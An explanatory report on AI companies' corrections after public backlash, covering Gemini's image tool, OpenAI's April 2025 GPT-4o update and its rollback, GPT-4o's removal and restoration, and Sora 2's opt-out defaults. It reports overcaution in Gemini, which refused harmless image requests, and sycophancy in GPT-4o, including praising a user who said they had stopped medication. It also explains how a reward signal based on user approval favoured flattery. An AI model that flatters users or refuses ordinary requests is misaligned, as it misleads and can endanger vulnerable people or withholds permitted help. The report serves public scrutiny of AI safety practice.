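# How AI companies correct safety decisions after a public backlash

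## What a walk-back is and how AI products are cleared for launch

A walk-back is a change that a company makes, in response to outside criticism, to a product, safeguard or policy it has already announced. AI companies test their products before release, sometimes for months, but users still find faults within days. The company then adds a safeguard (a technical or policy measure that limits what a model will do or who may use it), changes a setting, or takes the product down. This matters for AI governance because a company that corrects itself only after launch relies on the public to find faults its own reviewers missed.

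In an early and well-documented case, Google gave its chatbot Gemini the ability to generate pictures of people at the beginning of February 2024. Within three weeks users were posting historically inaccurate images, such as Black Founding Fathers, a female pope and a dark-skinned Nazi-era German soldier, according to Michigan Public's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"* (2024). Gemini also refused many requests for images of white people, and conservative commentators accused Google of anti-white bias. Google had paused the feature by February 22, according to Morris's *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (2024).

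A day later, in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan (2024) described two faults in the tool. Google had tuned it to show a range of people, so that a request for football players would not return a single ethnicity, but had not accounted for cases where a range is plainly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, promised staff better launch processes and more testing. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, said images of people could return within a few weeks, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai calls inaccurate Gemini responses 'unacceptable,' promises fix* (2024). They began returning in late August, six months after the pause, at first only for paying customers using English, according to Google's *New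 in Gemini*. The new version would not depict minors or make photorealistic pictures of identifiable people.

Similar cases came before and after Gemini. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within days of releasing it in March 2016 and apologized for its offensive tweets (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*). In June 2024, after security researchers objected to the original design of Recall, a Windows feature that saves regular snapshots of the user's screen, Microsoft said it would be off by default. More recently, *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later* (Stan, 2026) described a Google Earth feature that lasted a day and a Meta photo tool that lasted a week.

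### What counts as a walk-back

Many changes after launch are not walk-backs. A company may plan from the start to widen access in steps, without any outside complaint. Microsoft first gave its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 to selected customers, then released it to the public as a preview in August 2026, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). An ordinary bug fix is not a walk-back either, since the company finds the fault itself or hears of it through routine support. A company also sometimes weakens a safety commitment (a public statement of what it will or will not do to limit harm) without outside pressure.

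Outsiders can find it hard to tell a walk-back from a bug fix. During the Gemini affair, Elon Musk shared a screenshot in which the chatbot would not say whether libertarians or Stalin had done more harm. By the time Michigan Public published its story, the chatbot answered the same question plainly, describing the millions of deaths Stalin caused. Google may have acted because of the screenshot, or its engineers may already have been fixing such answers.

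A full walk-back has six steps: review, launch, discovery by outsiders, pressure, correction, and a test of the correction. Real cases skip some of them.

Companies have formal channels for discovering problems. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), which compares the safety frameworks that leading developers publish, lists reporting tools for users, anonymous ways for employees to raise concerns, logs of prompts, and, at some companies, bug bounties, which are payments for reporting faults. About half of the policies described a dedicated process for investigating incidents, though companies may do more than they publish. The Gemini images, however, reached the public through a string of posts on X. Google now lists social media among the signals it monitors after a launch, according to its *Progress Report* (2026).

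Pressure can come from users, journalists, investors, regulators or the company's own staff. In 2018 more than 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against a military AI contract, and that June Google announced it would let the contract expire, according to *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026). Companies also resist pressure. In another case from the same study, Air Canada claimed that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own behavior.

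When a company does give way, the correction takes one or more of these forms:

- A rollback withdraws an update and returns users to the earlier version.
- A restriction narrows what the product does or who may use it. The video company Synthesia, after a defamation incident, limited content creation to verified business customers and banned topics such as politics and race, according to *What Comes After Harm?* (2025).
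- A changed default keeps the feature but alters who takes part without doing anything. An opt-out default includes people or works unless they object, while an opt-in default includes only those who agree. Recall moved from opt-out to opt-in.
- Disclosure means that the company publishes something it had kept back, such as a test report.
- Rewritten text changes a policy, a contract or terms of use. The product itself may stay exactly as it was.
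- Withdrawal removes a product or feature, for good (Tay) or until a new version is ready (Gemini's images of people).

Researchers had worked out much of this list before most of the cases happened. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) proposed an incident response plan for models that turn out to be dangerous after release. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) summarizes the plan's options as a spectrum, from limiting particular users to shutting the model down, and adds that developers should set thresholds in advance for using them. In a walk-back, the company has usually set no such threshold, or has not made it public, and the volume of criticism prompts the correction instead. O'Brien and colleagues also expected companies to hesitate to make corrections, partly because doing so can harm them.

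### What happens before launch

Pre-launch review is the tests, expert checks and sign-offs a product passes inside a company before release. Practices differ, and the public knows them mainly from the companies' own descriptions.

Reviewers start with a list of risks and test the product against it. Much of this is automated evaluation, in which software feeds the model thousands of prompts and scores the answers. Red teaming is less predictable. Testers try to make the system misbehave, as a hostile user would, and Google describes the aim as finding risks "that standard evaluations might miss." Its content red team completed more than 350 of these exercises in 2025. Some companies also ask experienced staff or outside experts to use the product for a while and report anything that seems off. In an A/B test, some users get the new version and others the old one, and the company compares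 their reactions.

Microsoft has described in unusual detail how it reviewed MAI-Image-1, an image generator it launched in fall 2025. The developers focused on three risks: explicit violence, nudity and child safety. They first tested the model without filters, and hostile prompts produced some harmful images. They then turned on filters for prompts and images, ran their own adversarial prompts, added detectors for the borderline images that got through, and repeated the process on a public benchmark. A final check on child safety showed that the model might include children when the prompt only implied them, as in a scene of people jumping on a trampoline. The team made the filter stricter, knowing that it would also block some harmless images.

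Though careful, this procedure would probably have missed Gemini's fault, because historical accuracy was not among the main risks listed. A team can run many tests for nudity and violence without discovering that the model depicts Nazi soldiers as dark-skinned, unless someone thinks to request an image of a soldier.

After testing, a product needs sign-off. At Google DeepMind, a launch review forum approves each model release, while products built on the models go through separate expert reviews. At Microsoft, employees answer a few factual questions about a product, and the answers determine which requirements apply. The company also gives a "Sensitive Use" review to any product that could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft handled nearly 2,500 reviews of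 generative AI products and features and more than 450 Sensitive Use reviews. These counts don't show how many launches the reviewers stopped or delayed.

Around launch, the developer may publish a system card (Google and Microsoft call it a model card), which describes the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Some developers also let outsiders test a model early. Google gave the UK AI Security Institute early access to Gemini 3 and obtained assessments from independent firms such as Apollo Research.

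How much of this the law requires depends on the place and the risk. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that China requires providers of generative AI that could sway public opinion to register their models and pass a security assessment before release, and that discrimination is among the things these providers must avoid. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when a model has them. The law covers catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons. An embarrassing or degrading image generator is well below that level of risk, and the decision to launch it stays mostly with the company.

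### Missed risks, overruled warnings and accepted risks

A walk-back follows one of three outcomes in the company's review. In a missed risk, nobody tested for the harm or saw it. In an overruled warning, somebody raised the concern and the company launched anyway. In an accepted risk, the harm was a known consequence of a deliberate design choice. Accepting a risk is not always reckless. Microsoft knew its stricter child safety filter would block some pictures and judged the filter worth that drawback.

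The Gemini case looks like a missed risk. Bloomberg's sources, as SiliconANGLE relayed them, said the feature had gone through several internal reviews but that Google had not tested all the ways it might produce unexpected results. Google cofounder Sergey Brin blamed the failure "mostly" on "not thorough testing," according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *Sergey Brin, who 'kind of came out of retirement' to work on AI*. But an anonymous former employee told Fox Business, in *Former Google employee*, that Google assigned its reviews without any consistent method. This is one person's account of general practice, and even if it is right, it suggests sloppy review more than a warning that managers ignored.

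Without documents or testimony from inside the company, outsiders usually cannot tell whether it missed a risk or overruled a warning, because both lead to the same bad product. Companies also have a reason to say they missed the risk, since ignorance is easier to forgive. Accepted risks are easier to spot. For example, anyone can see a default setting, and somebody must have chosen it.

### The case for iterative deployment

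Many AI companies defend iterative deployment, the policy of releasing systems in steps and learning from real use what to fix. They therefore do not regard every correction after launch as a failure of review. The idea is older than ChatGPT. In its apology for Tay, Microsoft wrote that it could not predict every misuse "without learning from mistakes" and that good AI requires working with many people, often in public (reproduced in MSPoweruser's *Here's how Tay went wrong, and what Microsoft is doing about it*).

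OpenAI has developed the argument furthest. After two years of selling access to its language models, it reported that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most. The company wrote in *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab." It argued that people will use and abuse a product in ways no tester thinks of, so the developer should release it to a steadily larger group and improve the safeguards along the way.

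A later statement, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, bases the policy on a view of how AI progresses. If very powerful AI arrived in one sudden jump, developers would have to treat today's systems with more caution than their power alone would warrant. OpenAI says it took that approach with GPT-2, a language model that it at first held back for fear of misuse. It now expects a continuous series of better systems, so it thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. It adds that this approach gives society time to adapt and brings people the benefits sooner. OpenAI allows for an exception if a future model's risks outweigh its benefits, in which case it might test the model only in secure settings or limit it to trusted users. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, has accused the company of rewriting its history in this statement,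 as Fortune (2025) reported.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) argued that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior," so developers need close monitoring and the ability to pause or roll back, in addition to testing before release. Google's Raghavan had told the public something similar in 2024, writing that Gemini would sometimes produce offensive or inaccurate results and that Google would act whenever it identified an issue.

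### Five questions for every case

Whether companies keep that bargain depends on the details of each case. Five questions identify those details, and the Gemini pause provides one example of the answers.

1. What had the company promised before? Google had disclosed in July 2023 that it had a team dedicated to finding faults in its AI products.
2. Who found the problem? Users of X did, with ordinary prompts.
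3. How many days passed until the correction? The pause came about two days after the images began to spread. The repaired feature took six months.
4. What changed? Google switched off images of people, then brought them back on a new model with tighter limits. It also began "standardizing launch requirements" for AI features across the company, according to Google's *Building for our AI future*.
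5. Did outsiders test the result? In early March 2024 Brin said that Gemini was already "at least 80% better" on the cases Google had covered, which was the company's own measure on its own cases. When images of people returned in August, Google pointed to improved evaluation sets and red-teaming exercises, and named no outside tester.

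## Warnings missed or overruled in review: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Google explained what was wrong with Gemini's pictures but said little about how the tool had passed its reviews. A year later, OpenAI gave a much fuller account of its own failure. On April 25, 2025, the company finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users immediately complained that the chatbot flattered them absurdly. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. Its post-mortem of May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), covers how the company trained and reviewed the update and why it launched it. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), who had called OpenAI's first explanation "relatively thin," compared the second to a good report on a service outage.

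Researchers call this fault sycophancy, a model's tendency to seek the user's approval even when its answers are wrong or harmful. In the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that when a user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential." Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects users' reports from that week, including a more alarming one from a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT answered that it was proud of the user for speaking their truth.

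OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave, already contained the instruction "don't be sycophantic." Under the Spec, the facts in an answer should not depend on how a user phrases the question, and a user who asks for criticism should get it.

### What each review step showed

By April 2025 OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in less than a year. For each one, engineers tested many small changes separately, combined the promising ones into a candidate model, and put it through four kinds of checks.

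OpenAI begins its review with automated tests, which it calls offline evaluations. They cover mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The April update's scores "generally looked good," including those for behavior, but none of the tests measured sycophancy.

OpenAI informally calls its expert testing "vibe checks." Model designers who know the Model Spec well use a candidate model and judge whether it feels helpful and respectful. Only this step produced a warning. Some testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, and some worried about a change in its tone and style.

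The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly tested whether a malicious user could get harmful help from the model, and some checked its answers on subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI also had tests for hallucination and deception, but used them mainly to track progress rather than to stop releases. It reserved red teaming and tests for catastrophic risks for its most advanced models and for risky new products. None of these tests measured sycophancy, so a sycophantic model could pass them all. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the finalists for the April update were the candidates with the highest scores on intelligence and safety.

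OpenAI ran the A/B test on a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how much they used the product. The users liked the version that staff called HH, and four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users were also more likely to come back to it daily.

OpenAI had written down how its model should behave but did not require anyone to measure this before a launch, although tests for sycophancy already existed. A researcher had described the risk in 2021, and OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had built an evaluation for it in 2022. Georgetown Law points to two public collections of test questions. OpenAI also had research projects on related problems, such as models that mirror the user's emotions, but it acknowledged that this work was not yet part of its deployment process.

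### How thumbs-up data favored flattery

OpenAI shapes a chatbot's manner in two stages. It first trains the model on examples of ideal answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, the training system scores them, and the model becomes more likely to produce responses like those that scored well. Each score combines several reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct, is safe and is liked by users. Engineers decide how much weight each signal gets.

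The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. This was reasonable because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to reward agreement. OpenAI concluded that the update's changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check."

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a user wants to put their savings into the soggy cereal cafe and asks for an opinion. The model could answer candidly that few people would pay for the product, or flatter the user by calling the plan brilliant. The main signal scores the candid answer 8 out of 10 and the flattering one 5, while the thumbs signal scores them 4 and 9. If *w* is the weight of the thumbs signal, each answer's total score is (1 − *w*) × main + *w* × thumbs.

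| Weight of the thumbs signal (invented) | Candid answer | Flattering answer | Training favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 5.0 | Candid |
| 0.3 | 6.8 | 6.2 | Candid |
| 0.4 | 6.4 | 6.6 | Flattering |

The ranking reverses once *w* passes 0.375, even if no engineer wants a flattering model. The flattering answer's five-point lead on thumbs ratings then outweighs its three-point deficit on the main signal.

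Engineers can miss this problem when they test changes one at a time. In the same example, at a weight of 0.3, the candid answer still wins by 0.6, so the new signal looks harmless by itself. But if another change in the same update, such as better memory of the user's past conversations, adds 0.7 to the flattering answer, that answer wins. OpenAI similarly said that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that the combination may have made the model more flattering.

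An A/B test scored on user approval cannot catch flattery. If 40 percent of users give the candid model a thumbs-up and 90 percent give one to the flattering model, the flattering model wins. The test measures the same thing as the new reward signal, whether users liked the answer, so a model that has learned to exploit the signal will also do well on the test. Comparing pairs of answers or counting return visits doesn't help much, because these also measure what people like. The reviewers would have needed a measure that doesn't depend on approval, such as whether the model rates the same business plan higher when the user claims to have written it.

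The length of testing probably mattered too. A short trial mostly captures users' first reactions, and a compliment they enjoy at first can become annoying with repetition. In its initial explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused "too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

The thumbs data is unlikely to be the whole cause. OpenAI called its analysis an early assessment and said that memory made the flattery worse in some cases. There is also evidence that models pick up a good deal of sycophancy before they are trained on user ratings. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy at successive stages of training in several families of open models. On tests of social sycophancy, such as whether the model validates people who were in the wrong, the largest increase generally came with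 supervised fine-tuning. Results on factual questions were more mixed. This evidence is indirect because GPT-4o was not tested, but it suggests that removing the thumbs data would have reduced GPT-4o's flattery without eliminating it.

### The decision to launch

The update had scored well in automated evaluations, and users in A/B tests liked it, but some expert testers were uneasy. OpenAI's managers had to decide whether to hold it back "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers," and they launched it. The company later called this the wrong decision and said it should have paid closer attention to the testers. Willison considered the biggest mistake to be trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the experts' hands-on "vibe checks."

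Whether OpenAI missed the risk or overruled a warning depends on how clearly the testers had identified the problem. OpenAI wrote that staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" but that nobody had explicitly flagged it in hands-on testing. On this account, the testers sensed that something was wrong but could not identify it.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, gave a different account. A team called Model Behavior, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, ran the vibe check. A member told them the team had thought HH seemed off because its replies pushed too hard to keep the conversation going and validated the user too readily, in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

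Both accounts could be true if the staff discussed sycophancy on Slack but left it out of their formal test reports. Still, opening a channel about sycophancy shows that the team had identified the problem. In both accounts OpenAI overruled a warning, since even by its own account managers knew that experts were uneasy and went ahead. The warning was easier to dismiss because there was no sycophancy test, which left the testers without a measurement to weigh against the A/B results. Georgetown Law's brief lists questions that only internal documents could answer, including what the company knew before April 25 and who authorized the release.

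Commercial pressure may have led OpenAI to give the A/B test more weight. By April 2025, how often people returned to ChatGPT had become an important measure for the product team, and HH did well on it. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Times that the company tracks return visits because they show that the product is useful. Return visits may well be a sign of usefulness, but people also return to a chatbot that flatters them.

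### The rollback and the model underneath

The correction took less than a week.

- **Thursday, April 24:** OpenAI starts the rollout.
- **Friday, April 25:** The rollout is complete. Sam Altman, the chief executive, writes on X that the update "improved both intelligence and personality."
- **Sunday, April 27:** After two days of watching usage and feedback, OpenAI decides that the model is not behaving as it should. Late that night it changes the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly.
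- **Monday, April 28:** OpenAI begins a full rollback, which takes about 24 hours.
- **Friday, May 2:** It publishes the longer post-mortem.

The correction was fast by software standards. Anyone could demonstrate the fault by asking ChatGPT about a silly business idea and posting a screenshot of the answer, so users did not have to organize a campaign or wait for a regulator.

The rollback returned users to a version from late March, called GG inside OpenAI, that was also sycophantic. Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, GG was one of them. OpenAI kept it because it did not want to lose GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding. GG, though less sycophantic than the version it replaced, remained the default for hundreds of millions of people until August.

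Some of the people most at risk had never complained. In March, a month before HH, Altman and other leaders received a stream of emails from users who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. At the time, OpenAI was searching conversations for fraud and foreign influence operations, but not yet for signs of psychological distress. The Times later found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, and families have sued the company over several deaths. The reporting does not show how many of these crises a less flattering model would have prevented. Users whom a chatbot has convinced of their own genius will probably rate it highly, so ratings and public complaints are a poor way to find them.

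### What became of the promised reforms

The post-mortem ends with a list of changes to OpenAI's process. Georgetown Law observed in July 2025 that the company had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them. The system cards OpenAI has issued since then allow a partial check.

OpenAI promised to make sycophancy tests part of its deployment process. It published the first results three months later, in August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. The tests scored each model's answers to a fixed set of realistic messages, with lower scores meaning less sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 chat model scored 0.052. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophantic answers were 69 percent less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o for free users and 75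 percent less common for paying users. GPT-4o was therefore still more sycophantic than GPT-5 after the rollback and the change to its system prompt.

OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training GPT-5. This directly addresses the earlier problem by restoring a signal that offsets user approval, but it makes the test result harder to interpret. A model trained to score well on a measure of flattery may become more honest, or it may learn to flatter in ways the measure misses. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, raised this worry but granted that subtler flattery was a large improvement in the short term. The system card does not describe the scoring in enough detail for outsiders to tell how far the worry applies.

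Later cards do not continue the series. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (November 2025) and *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) give no sycophancy score. The contents of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (August 2026), the card for ChatGPT's new default models, list no section on the subject. These cards report instead on mental health, self-harm and "emotional reliance," meaning unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. The newer tests address the gravest harms that flattery can contribute to, and some simulate long conversations, which the older ones did not, but they don't measure whether ChatGPT still praises bad business plans.

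OpenAI may well run the missing tests privately. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists sycophancy among the company's targeted assessments. On the same day, OpenAI published *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), which reports a broad test of how well its models follow the Spec. The test used 596 prompts, and another OpenAI model graded the responses. GPT-4o complied in 72 percent of cases, GPT-5 Instant in 82 percent and GPT-5.3 Instant in 84 percent. Guo and Wolfe give no separate percentage for sycophancy and warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously.

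OpenAI's most important promise was to block launches over behavior problems, such as deception or personality, based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good." Outsiders can see some of the launches OpenAI allowed, but they may not hear about any it blocked.

OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025 although both versions did slightly worse than their predecessors on the offline test of emotional reliance. Early measurements on live users also suggested a decline for the Instant version, but with low statistical confidence. OpenAI disclosed this and said it was investigating. In August 2026 it released GPT-5.6 Sol despite a statistically significant decline on its simulated self-harm conversations. The share of acceptable responses was 90.1 percent, down from 96.7 percent for the June version of the previous model. OpenAI said it had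 seen no increase in bad responses during online tests and would keep monitoring.

The reasoning resembles that of April 2025, when reassuring data from live users also outweighed a worrying result before launch. One difference is that the online tests of 2026 counted harmful responses rather than how much people liked the model, so they could in principle have detected the fault. Another is that OpenAI makes the offline tests deliberately hard, so a score of 90.1 percent does not mean that one in ten ordinary conversations goes wrong. That score is also higher than the May version's 85.2 percent. A company can reasonably release a model despite a decline of this size if the model is better in other respects. But a commitment to block launches means little unless the company says how large a decline would block one, and none of these cards gives a threshold.

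OpenAI has since used the word "blocking" for a different kind of behavior. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model had to pass alignment evaluations before staff could use it internally. OpenAI introduced this requirement, along with other security measures, because of the model's hacking ability. OpenAI can therefore make a behavioral test a condition of deployment, but this does not show that it does so for personality or flattery.

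OpenAI said it planned to add an opt-in alpha phase "in some cases," letting interested users try a model and comment before launch. A single trial would be enough to keep that promise. The system cards for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5 Instant describe trials on live traffic but don't mention an alpha phase. It would have been useful, because volunteers can explain in writing what bothers them, which thumbs ratings don't capture.

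OpenAI's record is best on its promise to publish notes on known limitations. It had not formally announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and it promised to announce even small updates and explain their weaknesses. OpenAI did publish the declines in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6, but some of its explanations lack detail. Willison complained that the GPT-5.1 card gave "vanishingly little detail" about what the company's internal benchmark measures beyond the names of its categories.

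### When users demanded the old model back

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT's menu. Many users were furious. Some found GPT-5 stiff and robotic, according to Surge AI, a company that evaluates models, and some felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI reversed the removal within 24 hours after many requests from paying customers, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. Paying subscribers could again choose GPT-4o.

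This was also a reversal, and a faster one than the April correction, but it restored access to the riskier product. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that in October, Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations. Public anger had pushed OpenAI toward safety in the spring because flattery annoyed the loudest users. In the summer, the loudest users missed GPT-4o's warmth, and responding to them worked against safety.

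The wishes of subscribers who wanted GPT-4o back deserve some weight. OpenAI (2026) later explained that they had asked for more time to move their work, including creative projects, and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. An adult can like a warm chatbot without being deluded by it, and removing a tool overnight disrupts people who rely on it. OpenAI could have addressed much of this complaint by giving notice before removing the model. The restoration was also limited, since GPT-5 remained the default.

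The pressure did affect the default model, however. Soon after the launch, OpenAI announced that it was making GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier," with small touches such as "Good question," and said that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. OpenAI had promised in May to announce subtle changes and test them for sycophancy, and it did both here, though the notice gave no figures. In *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quoted the notice and complained that praise now appeared in responses where it had not before.

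OpenAI said that its October 3 update, prepared with more than 170 mental health experts, reduced unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65 to 80 percent. That same month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" to all employees. He wrote that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users, four employees told the Times. A linked memo set a goal of 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year.

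GPT-5.1 followed in November. OpenAI described its Instant version as more conversational, and later said that feedback from GPT-4o's admirers had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and its successor. The model did slightly worse on emotional reliance than the October version, though better than the GPT-5 of August. Nothing OpenAI has published shows that the added warmth caused the decline. One outside review, *GPT-5.1 Follows Custom Instructions and Glazes*, concluded that the model flatters users lavishly, which is what "glazes" means in slang.

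OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on February 13, 2026. This time it gave two weeks' notice and pointed to settings that let users choose a friendlier tone or adjust the chatbot's warmth. It said only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The figure probably understates users' attachment to the model, because after August 2025 only paying subscribers could select it. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so 0.1 percent could still be several hundred thousand people.

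OpenAI did not give way this time. It kept GPT-4o available to outside developers through its API, according to its post *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users were already building their own versions of the model in the days before the deadline.

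## Opt-out defaults reversed after launch: Sora 2 and Meta's image tools

A default setting is a deliberate choice about what happens to people who say nothing, unlike GPT-4o's flattery, which OpenAI did not intend. OpenAI made such a choice for Sora 2, the video generator it launched on September 30, 2025. Meta made two in 2026, first for an image tool and then for the contract that governs its business accounts. In all three cases the company included people or their work without asking, and began to back down within three days of the public finding out.

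### How a default shifts the work

An opt-in default requires the company to find the owner of a character or the person in a photo, explain what it wants and get an answer before it uses anything. Under an opt-out default, the owner has to hear about the product, work out which of their works it affects, send an objection and check that the company honors it, then repeat the process for the next company's product. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, who leads the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA, said of Sora 2 that rights holders could not feasibly find every use of their material, according to MPR News' *Hollywood pushes OpenAI for consent*.

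A default matters most when few people change it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a video app could use characters belonging to 1,000 owners, and that only 50 of them opt in or out in the first month. The others haven't heard of the app, have no lawyer available or don't care enough. Even if the owners' wishes are the same in both cases, the app would have the characters of at most 50 owners that month under an opt-in default and at least 950 under an opt-out default.

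The default also determines who is harmed when a safeguard fails. A video model that has learned what SpongeBob looks like can draw him regardless of the policy, so the company needs filters that recognize him in a prompt or a finished video. Under an opt-in rule, those filters have to block every character the company has no permission to use. An opt-out rule is much easier to enforce because the filters only have to block characters whose owners have complained, and a video of any other character doesn't count as a filter failure.

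An opt-out default is attractive for a new product. A new video app needs videos to hold people's interest, and users who face an empty prompt box tend to reach for something they already know. Scientific American's *Marilyn Monroe in Game of Thrones?* compares Sora with the early YouTube, "an infringement engine until a lawsuit pushed it to fingerprint every upload." Twitch and TikTok also survived similar copyright troubles. The comparison leaves out platforms that did not survive, but a founder could easily conclude from it that a company should get content first and permission later.

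### Sora 2's rules for characters and for people

OpenAI let Sora 2 use copyrighted characters unless their owners opted out, and talent agencies and studios warned their clients to do so, according to Cartoon Brew. Living people, by contrast, had to opt in. eWeek's *OpenAI Is Going To Let Copyright Holders Opt Out of Sora 2* explained that the app would not make videos of recognizable public figures without their consent, and that individuals could control who made or viewed "cameos" of them.

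Users immediately made videos of Pikachu, Mario and the casts of *Dragon Ball Z* and *Rick and Morty*. SpongeBob appeared as a dictator giving a speech in one clip and cooking illegal drugs in another. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the major Hollywood studios, said that videos infringing its members' work had "proliferated on OpenAI's service and across social media." Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, told reporters that many of the cartoon videos would infringe copyright and that OpenAI was exposing itself to "quite a lot of copyright lawsuits," according to CNBC's *AI Sam Altman and the Sora copyright gamble* (2025).

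On Friday, October 3, three days after the launch, Sam Altman announced a change on his blog. Free Malaysia Today's *OpenAI to boost content owners’ control for Sora AI video app* (2025) reported that studios would be able to block the use of their characters. That day, Sora was the most popular free app in Apple's App Store, according to a news report that Awesome Capital (2025) reposted. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI announces sweeping new copyright rule for Sora 2* attributed the app's rapid growth partly to its permissive rules. This is plausible, but no version of Sora launched with stricter rules for comparison. The app was also new, free and technically impressive, and might have topped the chart anyway.

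Altman promised rights holders "more granular control" over the characters people could generate. He compared the new system to the opt-in rule for people's likenesses, with further controls. Rights holders would be able to specify how people could use their characters, "including not at all." He said OpenAI would try sharing revenue with those who allowed their characters to be used. He warned that some videos would get past the controls and that the system would take time to get right.

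The post did not say what the default would be for characters whose owners did nothing, and journalists interpreted it in opposite ways. Tom's Guide told its readers that they could now opt out, while Gamereactor's *Sam Altman reveals "more granular control" for IP owners* reported that the policy was changing to opt-in. OpenAI's later statements were closer to opt-in. By late October it said it would block well-known characters on the app's public feed and take down existing videos that broke the rules, according to MPR News. It could not take down copies users had already posted elsewhere.

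### A risk OpenAI had discussed

With copyrighted characters, OpenAI accepted this risk rather than missed it. This is clearer than in most cases because Altman addressed the point himself. In *Sora update #1*, he wrote, "We of course spent a lot of time discussing this before launch," and added that with the product released the company could go beyond theory. OpenAI had also written an opt-out rule for these characters, so it knew users would make videos of them. It may still have underestimated how many videos people would make or how angry the studios would be.

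Altman's second point is the familiar argument for iterative deployment, and his post includes a good example. People were making far more videos per user than OpenAI had expected, often for tiny audiences, so the company would have to find a way to charge for them. OpenAI probably could not have discovered that without a launch. But it could have learned beforehand, by asking, that Nintendo and the Hollywood studios like to control their characters.

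For living people, OpenAI had required opt-in from the start, according to a joint statement it issued on October 20 with the actor Bryan Cranston, three talent industry bodies and SAG-AFTRA (2025). But when Sora 2 launched, some users were able to generate Cranston's voice and likeness without his consent, and he took the matter to his union. In the statement, OpenAI "expressed regret for these unintentional generations" and said it had strengthened its guardrails.

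If so, the company changed only how it enforced the policy. OpenAI had anticipated the harm, since it had a rule against it, but its filters did not reliably apply the rule. It is not public whether reviewers tried the names of famous actors before the launch, which would have taken little effort.

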